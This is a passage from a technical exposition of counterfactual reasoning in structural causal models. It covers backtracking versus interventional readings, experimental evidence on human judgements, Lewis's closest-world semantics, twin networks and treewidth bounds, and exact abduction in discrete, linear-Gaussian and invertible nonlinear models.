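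The method is more useful when the evidence leaves several values of u possible. Liu and colleagues show that for any observation and antecedent, some backtracking conditional reproduces their answer, so the method fits the definition of von Kügelgen and colleagues. They also offer a version that requires the hypothetical exogenous variables to be independent, as the original ones were before any evidence. This requirement can change the result. In one of their three-variable models, the first version divides the probability equally between two outcomes, while the second gives a single outcome.

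Their experiments use invented models with at most ten variables and assume that the equations and P(u) are known. The number of possible values of u can also grow exponentially with the number of equations. If each equation has two solutions for its exogenous input, 30 equations can give more than a billion combinations to compute forward.

The rule requires a choice of units instead of a choice of P_B. If we record U_X on a scale ten times finer and change the first equation to X = U_X / 10, the model's predictions and all its interventional counterfactuals stay the same. But the same change in X now adds a hundred times as much squared distance along U_X, and the nearest point gives Z = 3.01 instead of 3.5. Anyone who uses the method therefore has to justify the scale of unobserved variables.

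### Which reading people use

Psychologists have tested both readings with variants of the firing squad. In a 2005 experiment by Steven Sloman and David Lagnado, participants learned that A causes B and C, that B and C each cause D, and that D had occurred. 80 per cent said that D would still have occurred if B had not, and 79 per cent said that A would still have occurred. Both answers match the intervention reading. Lance Rips and Brian Edwards then described mechanical devices with the same structure, and almost everybody gave the opposite answers.

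In *Back on track*, Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2013) attribute part of the conflict to the order of the questions. Sloman and Lagnado had asked about D first and then about A, whereas Rips and Edwards let participants choose, and most began with A. Gerstenberg and his colleagues first repeated the device experiment with 40 people and obtained very similar answers. They then assigned 320 people to one order or the other. Participants backtracked more when they had to consider the cause A first, and most of those who considered the effect D first did not backtrack. In the earlier work, people also backtracked less when B was described as having "failed" than when it was described as having "not operated", presumably because a failure suggests that something went wrong with B alone.

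Lucas and Kemp, in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning* (2015), offer a model that covers both habits. Each exogenous variable keeps its actual value with probability s, and otherwise takes a fresh value from its prior. Navarre, Quillien and colleagues, in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* (2026), added commitment, a tendency to treat one's earlier answers as facts about the hypothetical world. They fitted several models to the data from the 320 participants and measured each model's error on a condition left out of the fitting. The error was 64.6 for backtracking with commitment, 72.2 for intervention with commitment, 75.4 for backtracking without it and 77.2 for intervention without it, compared with 83.2 for random guessing.

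Commitment improved the predictions more than backtracking did. Someone who has just said that A would not have operated tends to stay consistent with that answer when asked about D. The data therefore count against intervention as a complete account of how people interpret counterfactuals, but they don't show that people have a settled preference for backtracking. Pearl himself has said that the evidence for his theory as a description of human thought is mixed.

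### Why Balke and Pearl chose intervention

Balke and Pearl base their defence on the purpose of counterfactuals. They describe a boy, Johnny, who pulls Sarah's pigtail and gets her milkshake on his head. His mother tells him that if he hadn't pulled it, Sarah wouldn't have dumped her drink on him. The remark can't undo what happened, but he can learn from it what his own action does when everything else stays the same. If Johnny backtracked, he might conclude that he pulls pigtails in the same circumstances in which Sarah pours milkshakes, and that he might as well pull the pigtail.

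They also reject "If Kennedy were alive today, then Oswald would have been alive as well". Jack Ruby would have had no reason to shoot Oswald if there had been no assassination, but Kennedy's being alive today doesn't cause Oswald to be alive. They think an indicative sentence would better express the inference from one to the other.

The AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg gives a harder case for them: "If John had Koplik spots, he'd have measles." These spots are an early sign of measles, and the sentence sounds natural to many people. Balke and Pearl have to call it false, since some other mechanism might have produced the spots. They accept this drawback to keep an interpretation that is useful for controlling things.

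Pearl's own reason for replacing the equation is partly technical. Replacement lets any variable take any value without contradicting the rest of the model, and it requires no judgement about which changes to the past are small. It does assume that u would have been exactly the same, which nobody can observe either, but it doesn't require choosing a number like r.

von Kügelgen and colleagues don't want to abolish intervention. They consider the two readings suited to different tasks, and quote the philosopher James Woodward's view that backtracking belongs in diagnosis, where the question is how the past would have had to differ. A bank that tells a rejected applicant to earn $5,000 more should use intervention, they say, because the raise will also affect her savings. An engineer who asks why a machine stopped wants to be led back to the cause.

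### Lewis's closest worlds

David Lewis's theory of most similar worlds also avoids backtracking in ordinary cases. A small "miracle" makes the antecedent true, and events then follow the laws. Pearl's edit to an equation plays the same role as the miracle.

The match becomes exact if we treat a world as a value of u and the values of all the endogenous variables. The closest world in which X = x is then the one with the same u that solves the equations of M_x. In 1976 Lewis proposed a way to revise probabilities, called imaging, that moves all of each world's probability to the closest world where the antecedent holds. If we start with probabilities updated on the evidence, imaging gives the same result as action and prediction.

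Lewis's theory leaves open what makes worlds similar, and the equations specify it. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, gives the example of a forest fire after both a lightning strike and a dropped match. If either is enough to start a fire, the closest world without the match still has a fire. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, that world has no fire. The lightning, the match and the fire occur in both cases, so these facts alone don't determine whether the closest world has a fire.

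Galles and Pearl claimed that for models without loops, causal models place no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond Lewis's. Halpern found this too strong as it stands. Suppose three variables each have the value 0 or 1, and the actual world is (0, 0, 0). Let the next closest world be (1, 0, 0), then (1, 1, 1), with all the others further away. The closest world where the first two variables are 1 is (1, 1, 1), so setting them to 1 makes the third 1. Likewise, setting the first and third to 1 makes the second 1. By reversibility, setting only the first to 1 should also make the second 1, but the closest such world is (1, 0, 0). Lewis's theory permits this ordering, but no causal model with unique solutions can produce it.

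Halpern proved that the claim is correct if we also restrict Lewis's worlds to orderings that respect a causal order among the variables. If the equations contain loops, each theory allows some patterns of counterfactuals that the other rules out, even when the equations always have a unique solution.

Backtracking fits into Lewis's framework too. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that it can arise only if the closest world may have a different u from the actual world. A modeller can move gradually between the non-backtracking and backtracking readings by fixing some variables and leaving others free.

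## Exact abduction in discrete models

When every variable in a model has finitely many values, abduction can always be done exactly with a table like the one used for the nervous rifleman. The table can be too long to write out, but practical methods reach the same answer without it.

### Response functions

Hidden circumstances don't always form a finite list. Whether a rifleman fires may depend on his mood, his hearing, the state of his trigger and the temperature that morning. Balke and Pearl deal with this by grouping circumstances according to their effect. Once we fix all of them, the rifleman's equation becomes a function from the captain's signal to the shot. The signal and the shot each have two values, so only four functions are possible.

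| r | If there is no signal | If there is a signal | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | holds fire | holds fire | his gun has jammed |
| 1 | holds fire | fires | he obeys |
| 2 | fires | holds fire | he has the signals mixed up |
| 3 | fires | fires | he is nervous |

Two sets of circumstances with the same function lead to the same shot whatever the captain does, so no counterfactual about the modelled variables depends on which one was actual. We can therefore replace all the circumstances with one variable r that has one value for each function, and give each value the total probability of the circumstances with that function. Balke and Pearl call r a response-function variable. The rifleman's nerves in the earlier example were already such a variable, with probability 0.9 on r = 1 and 0.1 on r = 3.

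Suppose the four functions have probabilities 0.05, 0.80, 0.05 and 0.10. The captain gave no signal and the rifleman did not fire. This rules out r = 2 and r = 3, and the remaining probabilities add up to 0.85. If the captain had signalled, the rifleman would have fired only if r = 1, which now has probability 0.80 / 0.85, or about 0.94. Before the evidence, the probability that he would fire on a signal was 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90.

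The same rewriting works for any discrete mechanism. However, records of signals and shots alone usually don't determine the four probabilities. If one hidden circumstance affects two mechanisms, their response-function variables are dependent and need a joint distribution. An example is the coin that decided both the match and the oxygen.

### How many functions there are

A response function assigns one value of the effect to each combination of values of the causes. If the effect has n possible values and its causes have m combinations, there are n^m response functions. The number m is the product of the number of values each cause can take, so each additional binary cause doubles it.

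| Binary causes | Combinations, m | Functions of a binary effect, 2^m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |

A modeller with five binary causes needs only 32 numbers for ordinary predictions, one probability of the effect for each combination of causes. A full distribution over response functions takes about 4.3 billion numbers. Balke and Pearl therefore expect the number of causes per variable and the number of values per variable to have the largest effect on how much computation counterfactuals need.

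One remedy is to assume more about the mechanism. Suppose that five riflemen shoot at a prisoner, each bullet may miss independently of the others, and he dies if at least one hits. Statisticians call this mechanism a noisy OR. Each link from a shot to a hit has four response functions, so three free probabilities describe it and fifteen describe all five links. Balke and Pearl recommend such assumptions only where the modeller believes they approximate the real mechanism well.

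It also helps to leave out hidden variables that the question doesn't involve. Balke and Pearl prove that, when the response-function variables are independent, the one for a variable X matters to a counterfactual only if three conditions hold:

- The antecedent can affect X.
- The evidence concerns X or something downstream of X.
- X is not already a deterministic function of its modelled causes.

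If the antecedent can't affect X, then X has the same value in both worlds, and its ordinary conditional probabilities are enough. If the evidence gives no information about X's mechanism, abduction leaves X's response-function variable at its prior distribution.

Suppose we ask whether the prisoner would have died had rifleman B not fired. B's shot can't affect A's, so A does the same thing in the hypothetical world as in the actual one. We can drop nerves as a separate variable and record only that A fires with probability 0.1 when there is no signal. A fired in every case in which the prisoner died, so the prisoner would certainly have died. This avoids the earlier error of multiplying the separate posteriors for the order and the nerves.

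### The twin network

Even so, a model may contain many hidden variables that matter. A table of the posterior over thirty binary ones would have about a billion entries and fill about 8.6 gigabytes at eight bytes each. If the thirty are response-function variables for mechanisms with two binary causes, each has sixteen values, and the table would have about 10^36 entries, more than any computer could store.

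But a counterfactual asks for a single probability, and the posterior over all the hidden variables is only a means of getting it. Balke and Pearl's algorithm goes straight to the probability:

1. Draw the causal diagram with the exogenous variables included, and add a second copy of every endogenous variable. Each copy has arrows from the copies of its endogenous causes and from the same exogenous variables as the original.
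2. Set the original variables to the values in the evidence.
3. Remove every arrow into the copy of the antecedent variable, and set that copy to its hypothetical value.
4. Compute the probability of the outcome's copy, using any standard algorithm for conditional probabilities.

The network for the nervous rifleman has ten variables: U, W, C, A, B, D and the copies C*, A*, B* and D*. We condition on D = 1. To suppose that A had not fired, we remove the arrows from C* and W into A* and set A* = 0. The probability of D* = 0 given D = 1 is then 0.041, as before.

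The twin network avoids storing the posterior, though *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (Habib, Belle and He, 2026) describes it less accurately as circumventing the abduction step. The evidence about D still changes the probabilities of U and W, and the change reaches D* because both halves of the network depend on the same U and W. The saving comes in step 4, where the algorithm can sum over one variable at a time and keep only the numbers that later steps need.

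A longer example shows how much this can save. Thirty people pass a yes-or-no message down a line. Each repeats what they hear with probability 0.9, says yes regardless with probability 0.05, and says no regardless with probability 0.05. The first person hears yes and the last says yes. Would the last person still have said yes if the first had heard no?

Each person has a response-function variable with three values, so the full posterior covers 3^30, or about 206 trillion, combinations. With the twin network, we go down the line and track only what each person says and what they would have said, which means updating three probabilities thirty times. The pair starts as (yes, no). Each person leaves a differing pair unchanged with probability 0.9, or turns it into (yes, yes) or (no, no) with probability 0.05 each. Once the two worlds agree, they agree from then on. After thirty people, the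 pair still differs with probability 0.9^30 = 0.042, and (yes, yes) and (no, no) have probability 0.479 each. The last person actually said yes, so the probability that they would still have said yes is 0.479 / (0.479 + 0.042) = 0.92.

Software can also merge variables that must be equal in both worlds, as the statistical package bnlearn does by default. Its documentation page *Interventions and counterfactuals* gives an example with ten variables. The full twin network for that example has ten originals, ten copies and ten exogenous inputs, or 30 variables in total. The supposition changes a variable that affects only one other, so merging leaves 22.

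### Why no method is fast on every model

The line of people is easy because each person depends only on the one before. Other models are much harder. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, which are causal diagrams with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. An SCM without loops is a Bayesian network in which the tables of the endogenous variables contain only zeros and ones.

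*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains the result by noting that a network can encode a logical formula. In a network for "(a or b) and (not a or c)", three fair coins decide whether a, b and c are true, one equation evaluates each bracket, and another sets Y to 1 if both brackets are true and 0 otherwise. Four of the eight outcomes satisfy the formula, so P(Y = 1) = 1/2. For a formula with n coins, P(Y = 1) is the number of satisfying outcomes divided by 2^n. An algorithm that always computed this probability quickly would therefore let us check quickly whether any formula can be satisfied, a standard example of a problem believed to have no fast general solution.

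Computing the probability amounts to counting the solutions, which can be harder than finding one. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting is intractable even for formulas without the word "not". We can satisfy such a formula by making every variable true, so if the evidence is that Y = 1, we can find one explanation immediately, but the total probability of all the explanations remains hard to compute. Abduction in Pearl's sense needs that total to turn the prior into a posterior. Approximating the total doesn't remove the difficulty in general, as Huggins reports from Roth's 1996 version of the work.

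These are worst-case results. They show that some models defeat every known method, but they don't identify which models people can handle.

### Treewidth

Treewidth separates many of the easy models from the hard ones. It is a property of the undirected graph formed by joining every two variables in the causal diagram that are direct causes of the same variable, then ignoring the directions of the arrows. Eliminating a variable from this graph means joining all its remaining neighbours to one another and removing it. The variable and those neighbours form a cluster. The width of an order for eliminating all the variables is the size of its largest cluster minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any order.

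*The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) uses a graph in which four variables form a ring, with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1. Eliminating 2 creates the cluster {1, 2, 3} and joins 1 to 3. Eliminating 4 then creates the cluster {1, 3, 4}, leaving only 1 and 3. The largest cluster has three members, so the width is 2. No elimination order gives a smaller width, because every variable in the ring has two neighbours and eliminating the first one always creates a cluster of three.

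The clusters matter because eliminating a variable means summing over its values. To eliminate variable 2, we multiply the numbers that link it to 1 and 3, add the products for each of its values, and store one result for each combination of 1 and 3. If the variables are binary, this takes a table of 2³ = 8 products. A ring of a hundred binary variables has 2^100 joint states, but we can eliminate its variables one at a time with no more than eight products at each step.

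This method's running time grows linearly with the number of variables and exponentially with the width. When the variables are binary, each extra unit of width doubles the size of the largest table. At width 30, that table has 2^31 entries, or about 2.1 billion. A variable and all its direct causes end up in one cluster, so the treewidth is at least k if any variable has k direct causes. Kwisthout and colleagues note that engineers therefore try to limit the number of direct causes per variable.

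They also prove that no algorithm handles arbitrary networks of large treewidth in polynomial time if the satisfiability problem takes exponential time, as the widely used Exponential Time Hypothesis assumes. Some families of such networks may still be easy because of other structural features.

Someone with many queries about the same model can do most of the computation in advance. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) describes how to compile a causal diagram into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Each query then takes time proportional to the circuit's size, but in the worst case the circuit is exponentially large.

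### What the second world costs

A twin network is larger than the original network, and its two halves connect through every exogenous variable, so its treewidth could be much higher. Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022), in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning*, proved that the increase is limited. If the original network, with its exogenous variables included, has treewidth w, then the twin network has treewidth at most

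2w + 1

The proof modifies an elimination order for the original network so that each variable X is followed immediately by its copy X*. At the start, every neighbour of X or X* in the twin network is either a neighbour of X in the original network or a copy of one, because the copied arrows mirror the original ones. Eliminating X and X* only joins these neighbours and copies to one another, so the same property holds after every step. A cluster of w + 1 variables in the original network therefore becomes a cluster of at most 2(w + 1) in the twin network. Subtracting one gives a width of at most 2w + 1.

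In the firing squad with the nervous rifleman, the original network and the twin network both have treewidth 2. In the twin network, we can eliminate D, B and A and then their copies D*, B* and A* without creating a cluster of more than three variables. This leaves a ring of U, C, W and C*, which also has treewidth 2.

Han and colleagues give an example in which an order of width 2 becomes an order of width 5, so the bound on orders can't be improved. The largest increase in treewidth itself that they found by searching small networks was from 2 to 4. The true limit for treewidth is therefore either 2w + 1 or 2w.

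If the variables are binary, a cluster of w + 1 variables needs a table of 2^(w+1) entries, and a cluster of 2(w + 1) variables needs the square of that number. So on a fully specified discrete model, computing a counterfactual takes at most about the square of the time an ordinary query takes. If ordinary queries take polynomial time, so do counterfactuals, and exact abduction is intractable only where ordinary conditioning is too. But squaring can still add a lot of computation. At width 10, a table of 2,048 entries grows to at most 4.2 million, which a laptop can handle easily. At width 20, a table of 2.1 million entries could grow to 4.4 trillion.

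Balke and Pearl warned that counterfactuals take much more computation than ordinary conditional probabilities because response-function variables have so many values. Han and colleagues' result seems to conflict with this warning because the two comparisons use different baselines. Han and colleagues count the exogenous variables as part of the original network, whereas an ordinary query can do without them. With five binary causes, an ordinary query needs a table of 64 entries, which covers 32 combinations of causes and two values of the effect.

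For the twin network, we can sum over the 4.3 billion response functions in advance if the response-function variable is independent of the others. This gives a table with the probability of each pair of effects, one actual and one hypothetical, for each pair of combinations of causes. The table has 64² = 4,096 entries, so the work of answering the query again grows only as the square. The number of functions still affects the work of specifying the model and preparing the table.

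### More worlds and random networks

Some questions involve more than two worlds. Han and colleagues describe a half adder, a circuit with one gate that outputs the sum of two binary digits and another that outputs the carry. An engineer sets the inputs to 1 and 0 and sees the correct outputs. She then sets both inputs to 0, but the outputs wrongly stay the same. She wants to predict the outputs if both inputs are 1. This takes three copies of the circuit, which share the health of the gates but not the inputs. For N worlds, the treewidth is at most N(w + 1) − 1 by the same argument, so the computation required grows at most as the Nth power of that for an ordinary query.

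Han and colleagues also measured widths on random networks of 50 to 300 variables. They limited the number of direct causes per variable, drew 50 networks for each setting, and gave every endogenous variable its own exogenous input. Finding the best elimination order is NP-hard, so they chose one with a standard rule of thumb. They also tried "thinning", which removes some variables from the tables when other variables determine their values. The table gives average widths.

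| Variables | Maximum causes | Original network | Twin network | Twin network, thinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| 50 | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.9 |
| 75 | 5 | 21.3 | 38.5 | 31.8 |
| 300 | 3 | 40.1 | 72.4 | 61.8 |
| 300 | 5 | 82.5 | 152.7 | 124.3 |
| 300 | 7 | 114.4 | 215.1 | 178.8 |

The twin networks were always less than twice as wide as the originals. The extra width made no practical difference in the networks with 300 variables, because the original width of 82 already rules out ordinary queries by this method. It matters most in medium-sized networks. At 75 variables and up to five causes, the original width of 21.3 corresponds to a largest table of about 5 million entries, and the twin's width of 31.8 to one of about 7.5 billion. Ordinary queries would be quick on such a network, while counterfactuals would need tens of gigabytes of memory.

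The number of hidden variables also affects the width. Han and colleagues repeated the test without the extra exogenous inputs, so that only the few variables without causes introduced randomness. With 300 variables and up to five causes each, the thinned twin networks had an average width of 46.1 instead of 124.3. They attribute the gap to the larger space of exogenous values that the two worlds must share when every variable has its own hidden input.

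Answering a particular counterfactual can take less computation than these averages suggest, because the experiments used complete twin networks and a particular query lets us merge or drop variables. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) uses twin networks with merged variables for medical diagnosis. It explains that updating the exogenous variables directly is generally intractable in large diagnostic models because of their large treewidth.

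Habib and colleagues avoid the second copy. They work in ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules with probabilities, and rewrite the program so that the rules downstream of the antecedent use its hypothetical value. In their tests on artificial programs, this took about 35 per cent less time than the twin network. They also object that twin networks rely on untestable assumptions about independence across worlds.

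However, the rewritten program has only one version of each variable downstream of the antecedent, so it can't contain both the prisoner's actual death as evidence and his hypothetical survival as the outcome. Conditioning on the death in the rewritten program would repeat the mistake of putting the action before the abduction. The saving therefore applies only to questions whose evidence the antecedent could not have affected, which excludes most everyday counterfactuals.

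### Exact prediction is a hard sum too

The example with the logical formula had no observations, so the coins kept their prior probabilities and the hard part was computing P(Y = 1), which is prediction. Poole and Mackworth put computing a prior probability and computing a posterior in the same complexity class, in the chapter *Reasoning with Uncertainty* of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. Both are sums over the exogenous variables, and in a twin network a single elimination performs both abduction and prediction. So when we need exact answers, there is no general reason to call abduction the hardest step.

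Abduction can be harder than prediction when we accept a small error. Tossing the coins as many times as Hoeffding's inequality requires gives a close estimate of P(Y = 1), however long the formula is. But if we learn that Y = 1 and want to know how the coins landed, random tosses may never produce a case where Y = 1.

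## Abduction by solving the equations

Abduction doesn't require tables or random sampling when the evidence leaves only one possible value of u. This happens when we have observed every endogenous variable and every mechanism is bijective, meaning that, for fixed causes, each value of the exogenous input gives a different output. Each equation then has one unknown, its exogenous input, and one solution. Solving the equations gives u, and the posterior puts probability 1 on that value.

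### One unknown per equation

Pearl and colleagues illustrate this with a student called Joe. X is the time he spends in an after-school programme, H is the amount of homework he does and Y is his exam score, each measured in standard deviations from the average. The equations are:

- X = U_X
- H = 0.5X + U_H
- Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y

Joe has X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5, and we want to know what he would have scored with twice as much homework. Abduction consists of two subtractions:

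- U_H = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75
- U_Y = 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75

The action step replaces the equation for H with H = 2, and the prediction step then gives Y = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.90. Statisticians call the two 0.75 values residuals. Joe scored 0.75 more than his programme time and homework account for, and the calculation assumes he would have kept this advantage however much homework he did.

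We can use the same residuals to evaluate any other counterfactual about Joe. If he had spent no time in the programme, for example, his homework would have been 0.75 and his score 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.05.

We can solve each equation without looking at the others, so the treewidth of the causal diagram doesn't matter here. A fully observed model with 300 variables takes 300 small calculations, however densely its variables are connected. Loops don't affect abduction either, because each equation still has only one unknown.

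The prior P(u) also doesn't affect the result. Joe's 1.90 is the same whether residuals of 0.75 are common or rare, whereas the answer in the firing squad example depended heavily on how often the court ordered executions.

Observing every endogenous variable helps with abduction even if the mechanisms are not bijective. Liu and colleagues prove that if the exogenous variables start out independent, they stay independent once we know all the endogenous ones. There is then no "explaining away", so we can update each exogenous variable using its own equation alone. We remain uncertain only about which solution of each equation is the actual one.

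### Knowing only the exam score

Suppose we know Joe's score of 1.5 but not his homework or his time in the programme. There are now three unknowns and one equation. Substituting the equations into one another gives

Y = 0.9 U_X + 0.4 U_H + U_Y

Infinitely many combinations of inputs make this 1.5, so we need a prior. We assume the three inputs are independent and standard normal, so the variance of Y is 0.81 + 0.16 + 1 = 1.97.

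When the equations are linear and the inputs are normal, the posterior is normal too, and Balke and Pearl give formulas for it. Let the inputs have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and let the matrix S contain the coefficients that turn the inputs into the observed values o, so that o = SU. Then

K = ΣSᵀ(SΣSᵀ)⁻¹

mean of U given o = μ + K(o − Sμ)

covariance of U given o = Σ − KSΣ

K determines how much of the surprise in the evidence each input receives. Here S is the row (0.9, 0.4, 1), so K is (0.9, 0.4, 1) divided by 1.97. Multiplying K by 1.5 gives the posterior means, which we can compare with the values from the fully observed case.

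| | All three variables observed | Only Y observed: mean | Only Y observed: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| U_X | 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.77 |
| U_H | 0.75 | 0.305 | 0.96 |
| U_Y | 0.75 | 0.761 | 0.70 |
| Y, had H been 2 | 1.90 | 2.04 | 0.38 |

The last row comes from the submodel, where Y = 0.7 U_X + 0.8 + U_Y. Its mean is 0.7 × 0.685 + 0.8 + 0.761 = 2.04. If we knew nothing about Joe, the same equation would give a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.22, so we learn a lot from his score alone.

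The counterfactual score is less uncertain than any of the inputs, because the inputs must add up to the observed score. If U_X is higher than we think, U_Y is probably lower (their correlation is −0.85). Keeping the means and standard deviations in the table but ignoring the correlations would still give 2.04, with a standard deviation of 0.88 instead of 0.38.

The result again depends on the prior. Pearl and colleagues scale X, H and Y to have variance 1, so U_H has a variance of 0.75 and U_Y only 0.07. With those variances, the same exam score gives a counterfactual mean of 1.85 and a standard deviation of 0.26.

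The formula inverts a matrix with one row for each observed variable. The number of operations is proportional to the cube of the number of rows, so 1,000 observed variables take about a billion operations, or about a second on a laptop. Abduction in linear-Gaussian models therefore doesn't take time exponential in the treewidth, even when the evidence is incomplete.

### A shortcut for linear models

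Pearl and colleagues also give a way to find the mean without calculating the posterior of the inputs:

E[Y_x | e] = E[Y | e] + τ(x − E[X | e])

Here E[Y | e] is the average of Y given the evidence e, X is the variable the antecedent changes, and τ is the total effect of X on Y, the amount Y rises when an intervention raises X by 1. The formula holds because, in a linear model, changing X from its actual value to x changes Y by τ times the difference, whatever the value of u. Averaging over the posterior of u gives the result.

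For Joe, the variable is homework and τ = 0.4. Given his score of 1.5, his expected homework is 0.5 × 0.685 + 0.305 = 0.647. His expected counterfactual score is therefore 1.5 + 0.4 × (2 − 0.647) = 2.04, as before.

Cai and Kuroki (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Linear Structural Equation Models*, derive a matching formula for the variance that uses only the total effect and the covariances among the modelled variables, so the user doesn't have to specify a distribution for the hidden inputs separately. When Y is the only evidence, the formula reduces to τ² times the variance of H given Y. That is 0.16 × 0.883 = 0.141, and its square root is the 0.38 in the table.

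The shortcut also shows that some missing evidence doesn't affect the answer. If we know Joe's homework and score but not his time in the programme, U_X, U_H and U_Y are all uncertain, yet his score with H = 2 would still have been exactly 1.5 + 0.4 × (2 − 1) = 1.90. His time in the programme would matter if we asked what his score would have been with X = 1, because the answer is 2.4 − 0.9X, where X is his unknown actual time.

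Balke and Pearl apply the formulas to an economic model with a loop:

- coffee price = 0.5 × coffee demand + U_p
- coffee demand = −1.8 × coffee price + U_q
- tea demand = coffee price + U_r

The inputs have means 0, 19 and 3 and variances 1, 3 and 2, so on average coffee costs $5 and demand is 10 units for coffee and 8 for tea. If a government fixed the price of coffee at $7, the expected demand for coffee would be 19 − 1.8 × 7 = 6.4.

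Now suppose that the demand for tea is only 4 units. This suggests that coffee is cheap, with an expected price of $4.22, and the low price suggests that people want less coffee than usual. Abduction lowers the expected value of U_q from 19 to 17.73, so expected demand at $7 falls to 5.13.

An economist who looked only at past periods when coffee cost $7 would predict a demand of 9.66. The price reached $7 in those periods partly because people wanted a lot of coffee, and a price control wouldn't make them want more.

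### Other equations that can be inverted

Abduction can be just as direct when the equations are nonlinear. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have gradually let the exogenous input enter a mechanism with fewer restrictions. The main families of mechanisms differ in what we have to invert.

| Family | Mechanism | How to recover u | Main cost |
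|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | y = f(causes) + u | subtract f(causes) from y | one evaluation of f |
| Post-nonlinear | y = g(f(causes) + u) | undo g, then subtract f(causes) | one evaluation of f and one of the inverse of g |
| Monotone | y = f(causes, u), always rising with u | search for the u that gives y | about 20 evaluations of f for six decimal places |
| Normalising flow | a chain of invertible steps | undo the steps in reverse order | from one pass through a network to one per output component |

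In an additive-noise model, f can be arbitrarily complicated, even a large neural network, because we never have to invert it. We know the causes, so we can compute f forwards.

A post-nonlinear model passes the sum through an invertible function g. For example, salaries often vary by percentages, so g might be the exponential function. Suppose a worker without a degree earns $40,000, while similar people typically earn $32,000 without a degree and $48,000 with one. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives u = ln(40,000 / 32,000) = 0.223, which means she earns 25 per cent more than is typical. With a degree she would have earned 25 per cent more than $48,000, or $60,000. An additive model would instead carry over the $8,000 difference and give $56,000. Both calculations are easy, but neither establishes which equation is true.

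Undoing g can magnify measurement errors. Suppose an exam mark y, from 0 to 100, is an S-shaped (logistic) function of ability z, y = 100 / (1 + e^(−z)). A rounded mark of 50 puts z between −0.02 and 0.02, but a rounded mark of 99 puts it between 4.18 and 5.29. The inverse exists in both cases, but near the top it gives only a rough estimate of ability.

If a mechanism is monotone, with y always rising as u rises, we can find u without a formula for the inverse. We try a value in the middle of the possible range, see whether it gives a y that is too high or too low, and discard half the range. Twenty halvings narrow a range of length 1 to about a millionth. If we scale u to be uniform between 0 and 1, it is the person's percentile among people with the same causes. A worker at the 70th percentile of those without a degree would then, with a degree, have been at the 70th percentile of those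 who have one.

A normalising flow turns simple noise into data through a chain of invertible functions, with neural networks setting the details of each function. It is useful when a mechanism produces many numbers at once. In a common design, called autoregressive, each component of the output is its own noise value, scaled and shifted by amounts that depend on the earlier components. Abduction takes only one pass through the network, because we already know all the components and can compute every scale and shift together. During prediction we have to generate the components one after another, so 1,000 components take 1,000 passes. If the scales and shifts depend on the earlier noise values instead, prediction takes one pass and abduction has to go component by component.

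Other flows have no separate steps. Vishnubhatla and colleagues describe models in which a network gives a velocity at each moment, and noise becomes data by moving along these velocities from time 1 to time 0. To recover the noise, we start from the data and follow the velocities in reverse. A computer does this in small jumps, each of which takes at least one evaluation of the network, so 50 jumps to the noise and 50 back to the data take at least 100 evaluations.

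The jumps also introduce errors. Suppose a flow's velocity always equals the current position. If we go to the noise in 10 equal jumps and return in 10, using the velocity at the start of each jump, we recover only 90 per cent of the original value. With 100 jumps each way, we recover 99 per cent. The model is exactly invertible in theory, but the calculation breaks the rule that setting a variable to its actual value changes nothing.

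### When many values of u fit

Requiring mechanisms to be bijective is a strong restriction, and ordinary situations violate it. When they do, the evidence is consistent with a set of exogenous values instead of a single one, and abduction has to distribute the posterior over that set.

This problem always arises when a discrete outcome has a continuous input. Suppose Joe passes the exam if 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y is at least 1, and we learn only that he failed, with X = 0.5 and H = 1. The known causes contribute 0.75, so U_Y must be below 0.25. With H = 2 they would contribute 1.15, and he would pass if U_Y is at least −0.15. Under a standard normal prior, 59.9 per cent of the probability lies below 0.25, and 15.8 per cent between −0.15 and 0.25. The probability that he would have passed with H = 2 is therefore 15.8 / 59.9, or about 26 per cent. If we hadn't known that he failed, it would have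 been 56 per cent.

A continuous outcome can also have more than one explanation. Suppose an oven's temperature is off by an unknown amount u, measured in units of ten degrees, which has a standard normal distribution. Bread loses 2 points of quality for each unit the oven is too hot and 1 point for each unit it is too cold. A loaf has lost 1 point, so the oven was either 0.5 units too hot or 1 unit too cold. If the baker had set the oven one unit higher, the loaf would have lost 3 points in the hot case and none in the cold case.

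Liu and colleagues give the weight of each solution as

p(u) / |g′(u)|

where p(u) is the prior density and g′(u) is the slope of the outcome with respect to u. The slope matters because a loss between 1 and 1.01 points corresponds to a range of 0.005 units on the hot side and 0.01 on the cold side. The weights are 0.352 / 2 = 0.176 for the hot oven and 0.242 / 1 = 0.242 for the cold one, which gives probabilities of 0.42 and 0.58. The baker's expected loss at the higher setting is 0.42 × 3, or about 1.26 points.

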